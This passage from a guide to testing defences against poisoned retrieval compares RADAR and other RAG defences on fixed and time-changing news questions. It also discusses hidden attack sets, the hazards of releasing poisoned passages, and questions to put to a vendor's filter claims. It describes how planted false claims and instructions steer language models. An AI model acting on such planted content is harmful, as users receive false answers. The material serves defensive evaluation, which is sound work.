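The table compares RADAR with four other defences when the top-ranked page contains a false claim. AstuteRAG combines the retrieved text with the model's own knowledge, and ReliabilityRAG selects passages that are consistent with one another. The fixed test uses a different set of news questions, RealTimeQA.

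| Defence | Fixed test: correct | Fixed test: attacker's answer | Changing test: correct | Changing test: attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 53% | 26% | 53% |
| AstuteRAG | 21% | 10% | 48% | 17% |
| InstructRAG | 39% | 35% | 53% | 25% |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 20% | 45% | 34% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 64% | 19% | 54% | 28% |
| RADAR | 71% | 7% | 64% | 18% |

RobustRAG has the second-highest accuracy on the fixed test and the lowest of the five defences on the changing one. The passage of time may not fully explain this drop in rank, because the two tests also use different questions. The older defences also received every page from earlier dates along with the new ones, so their input contained more outdated text.

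Chen, Lyu and colleagues also tried a version in which the older defences kept only their previous answer. Without an attack, InstructRAG answered 83% of questions correctly in this version and RADAR answered 74%. The published comparison for this version covers planted instructions but not false claims, so it doesn't show which defence would do better against ordinary poisoning.

Questions like these make memorised answers less useful, since last year's answer may now be wrong. They also need an answer key with dates, because an attacker may promote a claim that used to be true. A tester should report how long a false answer persists after the poison is gone and how long the system takes to reflect a genuine change. If the pool moves its Sunday opening from 8 a.m. to 9 a.m., a defence that keeps the old time in use for a month gives users the wrong answer.

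### Holding back attacks and releasing poisoned data

Developers can tune a defence to any attack they can download. Maintainers should therefore publish some planted passages and keep others on their own server, where they run the submitted defences. If a filter lets through 5% of the public attacks and 25% of equally strong hidden ones, its designers have probably tuned it to the public set. Holding back a whole class of attack is a harder test than holding back more examples of a published class.

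Teams learn something about the hidden set from every score, so the maintainers should replace the set from time to time and limit how often each team can submit. A hidden set can't substitute for an adaptive attack, because its passages don't change in response to the defence under test.

Publishing poisoned passages can do harm outside the test, because a search engine or a company gathering training data might collect a false drug dose without the label marking it as false. Where the test allows it, maintainers can reduce this risk by using harmless claims about invented places. They can also distribute the passages separately from the clean corpus, in an archive that people must request.

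A unique marker in each file helps model developers exclude the file from training data. The testing software must remove the marker before each run, or a filter could identify the test files by searching for it. Maintainers should consider withholding text optimised against retrievers in current use, along with the code that produced it. They can still publish the rank of every poisoned passage and the outcome of every query.

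### Judging someone else's claim

Suppose a vendor tells the town that its filter "blocks 95% of poisoning attacks". The town can put these questions to the vendor:

1. What does the 95% count? If the filter removes 95% of planted passages and the attacker plants five per question, at least one could still get through for 23% of questions.
2. What did the attacker want, what could the attacker see or edit, and how many passages did the attacker add?
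3. Did the test use the same passage lengths, retriever, reranker, value of k and language model as the town's system?
4. How often did the attack succeed on that pipeline without the filter? If the rate was only 10%, the test says little about strong attacks.
5. How many correct answers did the filter cost on clean queries, in each language and domain?
6. Did anyone attack the filter knowing how it works? Who were they, and how long did they try?
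7. How many separate questions and documents lie behind the result, and how wide is the interval?
8. How many genuine passages supported each correct answer, and how many of them reached the model?
9. Could the model have answered the questions from memory?
10. Who checked the answers, and did they read the languages?
11. Which domain, language and attack gave the worst result, and which combinations did the vendor never run?
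12. Can another team obtain the same corpus, queries and software versions and repeat the test?
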